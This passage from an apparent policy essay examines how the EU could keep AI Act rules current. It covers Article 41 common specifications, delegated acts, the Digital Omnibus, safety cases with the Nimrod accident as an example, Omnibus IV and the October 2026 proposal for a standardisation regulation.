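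If a standard is missing, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt a common specification, its own technical text that also gives a presumption of conformity. Among other conditions, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request, missed its deadline or delivered an unsuitable text, and there must be no suitable standard already cited or expected within a reasonable period.

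CEN and CENELEC have twice missed the deadline for the risk management standard, so the first condition for a common specification is met. The second is doubtful, because iTeh Standards lists the standard, prEN 18228, for publication in March 2027, and that would be hard to call an unreasonable wait unless the date slips again. The Commission would also have to consult an advisory forum and submit its draft to a committee of member states. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it has to repeal the common specification, or the part that overlaps.

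One advantage of common specifications is that the Commission writes them, so the Ombudsman can investigate the process, whereas she can't investigate CEN and CENELEC. But Commission staff would have to find the engineers and human rights specialists whom a committee normally supplies, and might consult fewer of them.

The Commission can also be slow. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation also covers products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, and required the Commission to write common specifications for them. The original deadline was May 2020, but the Commission adopted the specifications in December 2022. They contain rules on risk management and list particular risks for each group of products. So the Commission can write the substance of a hazard analysis, but in this case it took more than five years after the law was passed.

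Teichmann also recommends using delegated acts to keep the AI Act current. These let the Commission change specified parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months, though either can extend that period by another three. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use them to add high-risk uses to Annex III, update the required technical documentation or change the 10²⁵ threshold for general-purpose models. It can't use them to rewrite Article 9, so a delegated act could bring a new kind of agent under that article but couldn't change what the agent's hazard analysis must contain.

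Legislators can also amend the law, sometimes faster than a committee writes a standard. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it entered into force a little over eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). However, the approaching August deadline put legislators under unusual pressure, and it is easier to agree on new dates than on how a company should analyse an agent.

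### Codes and safety cases

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models combines fixed duties with a state-of-the-art clause, and the AI Office can arrange a new edition without new legislation.

With a safety case, the company does most of the updating. When the benefits program becomes an agent, the company has to replace the claim "an officer reads every answer before anything happens" with a new claim and evidence for it, but it doesn't have to wait for a committee to meet. A well-written safety case should also show which evidence depended on the old claim, so the company knows what to repeat.

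In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, but *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that it had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a document to finish.

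The Nimrod team had far more relevant experience than the developer of a new AI agent would have, and an independent adviser was supposed to check its work. The accident shows that an open requirement can produce a large file in which nobody has dealt with the hazard that matters. It doesn't show that safety cases are useless, since Haddon-Cave recommended improving them rather than giving them up. A regulator could at least refuse any safety case with open hazards in it, a fixed rule that is easy to check.

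### Common specifications in the EU's product laws

Two sets of EU proposals would change the updating tools. The first, Omnibus IV, would make common specifications available under more product laws, including those on machinery and gas appliances, but would not amend the AI Act. The maker of the robot arm could therefore one day follow a common specification under machinery law, and the maker of the boiler with the combustion optimiser could follow one under gas appliance law.

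The agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) describes common specifications as an "exceptional fall-back solution" for cases where harmonised standards are missing or insufficient. Following them would remain voluntary. If international standards organisations do not cooperate and European bodies therefore can't adopt the relevant international standards, the Commission could, as a last resort, write a common specification without first requesting a standard. It would have to disclose information about any outside contractors who helped draft the specification.

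Some public control would remain. According to a European Parliament summary, Parliament can send the Commission a detailed explanation if it thinks a common specification doesn't fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission should assess the explanation and may amend the specification, so Parliament has no veto. According to the same summary, the last-resort power would end when the revised standardisation law enters into force.

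Negotiators reached the deal on 9 June 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* noted then that the Council and Parliament still had to approve it formally. The member states' representatives confirmed the deal on 26 June.

Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that extending these specifications before the wider reform of standardisation could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. It also points to an unresolved copyright problem. ISO sells its standards, whereas anyone can read EU law for free, so the Commission can't simply copy an ISO text into a common specification. If the Commission writes its own text, a company that exports the robot arm may have to satisfy two different documents.

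### The proposed standardisation regulation

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes an earlier plan to present the proposal as part of a "European Product Act". The package would also have revised the rules on market surveillance and the New Legislative Framework, the common structure for EU product laws on which the AI Act is based.

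According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. It would also let companies use interim documents to support conformity until a committee finishes the full standard. Under certain conditions, the Commission could make more use of technical specifications from outside the official system. Eunews adds that the Commission could send some requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and follow progress on a digital platform.

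Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies as a problem with the current standardisation system. She writes for OpenForum Europe, which advocates open-source software and expects open-source groups to benefit. An open-source group might revise a test for AI agents several times a year. Its members might include the companies that sell the agents, so the Commission would need to know who wrote the test before giving it legal effect.

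The deadlines seem less promising. EN 18286 took less time than the four-year average the Commission is aiming for, and it still came late. A clearer deadline would help only if something happened when CEN and CENELEC missed it. The Commission could respond with a common specification, provided it had the staff to write one in time.

Consumer and small-business groups support the general aim but worry about who will take part. ANEC, the European consumer body for standardisation, wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that harmonised standards comply with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also asks for a permanent team of specialists in the Commission to replace the outside consultants who now assess draft standards. Such a team could speed up the checks without removing them, which is a better way to save time than skipping consultation.

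The Commission's proposal would strengthen duties to involve small companies, civil society and public authorities, and would provide free access to standards developed under EU law. The Brussels Times reports that a new expert centre would provide "strategic steering". In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three small-business groups welcome the objectives but call for stronger representation of small companies.

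Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the regulation, so it will probably come too late to speed up prEN 18228, but it might help with the second edition or a supplement on AI agents. An interim document could let companies use new test methods while the committee debates the rest. An expiry date would make it safer, because a committee that has given companies something to follow has less reason to finish the full standard.
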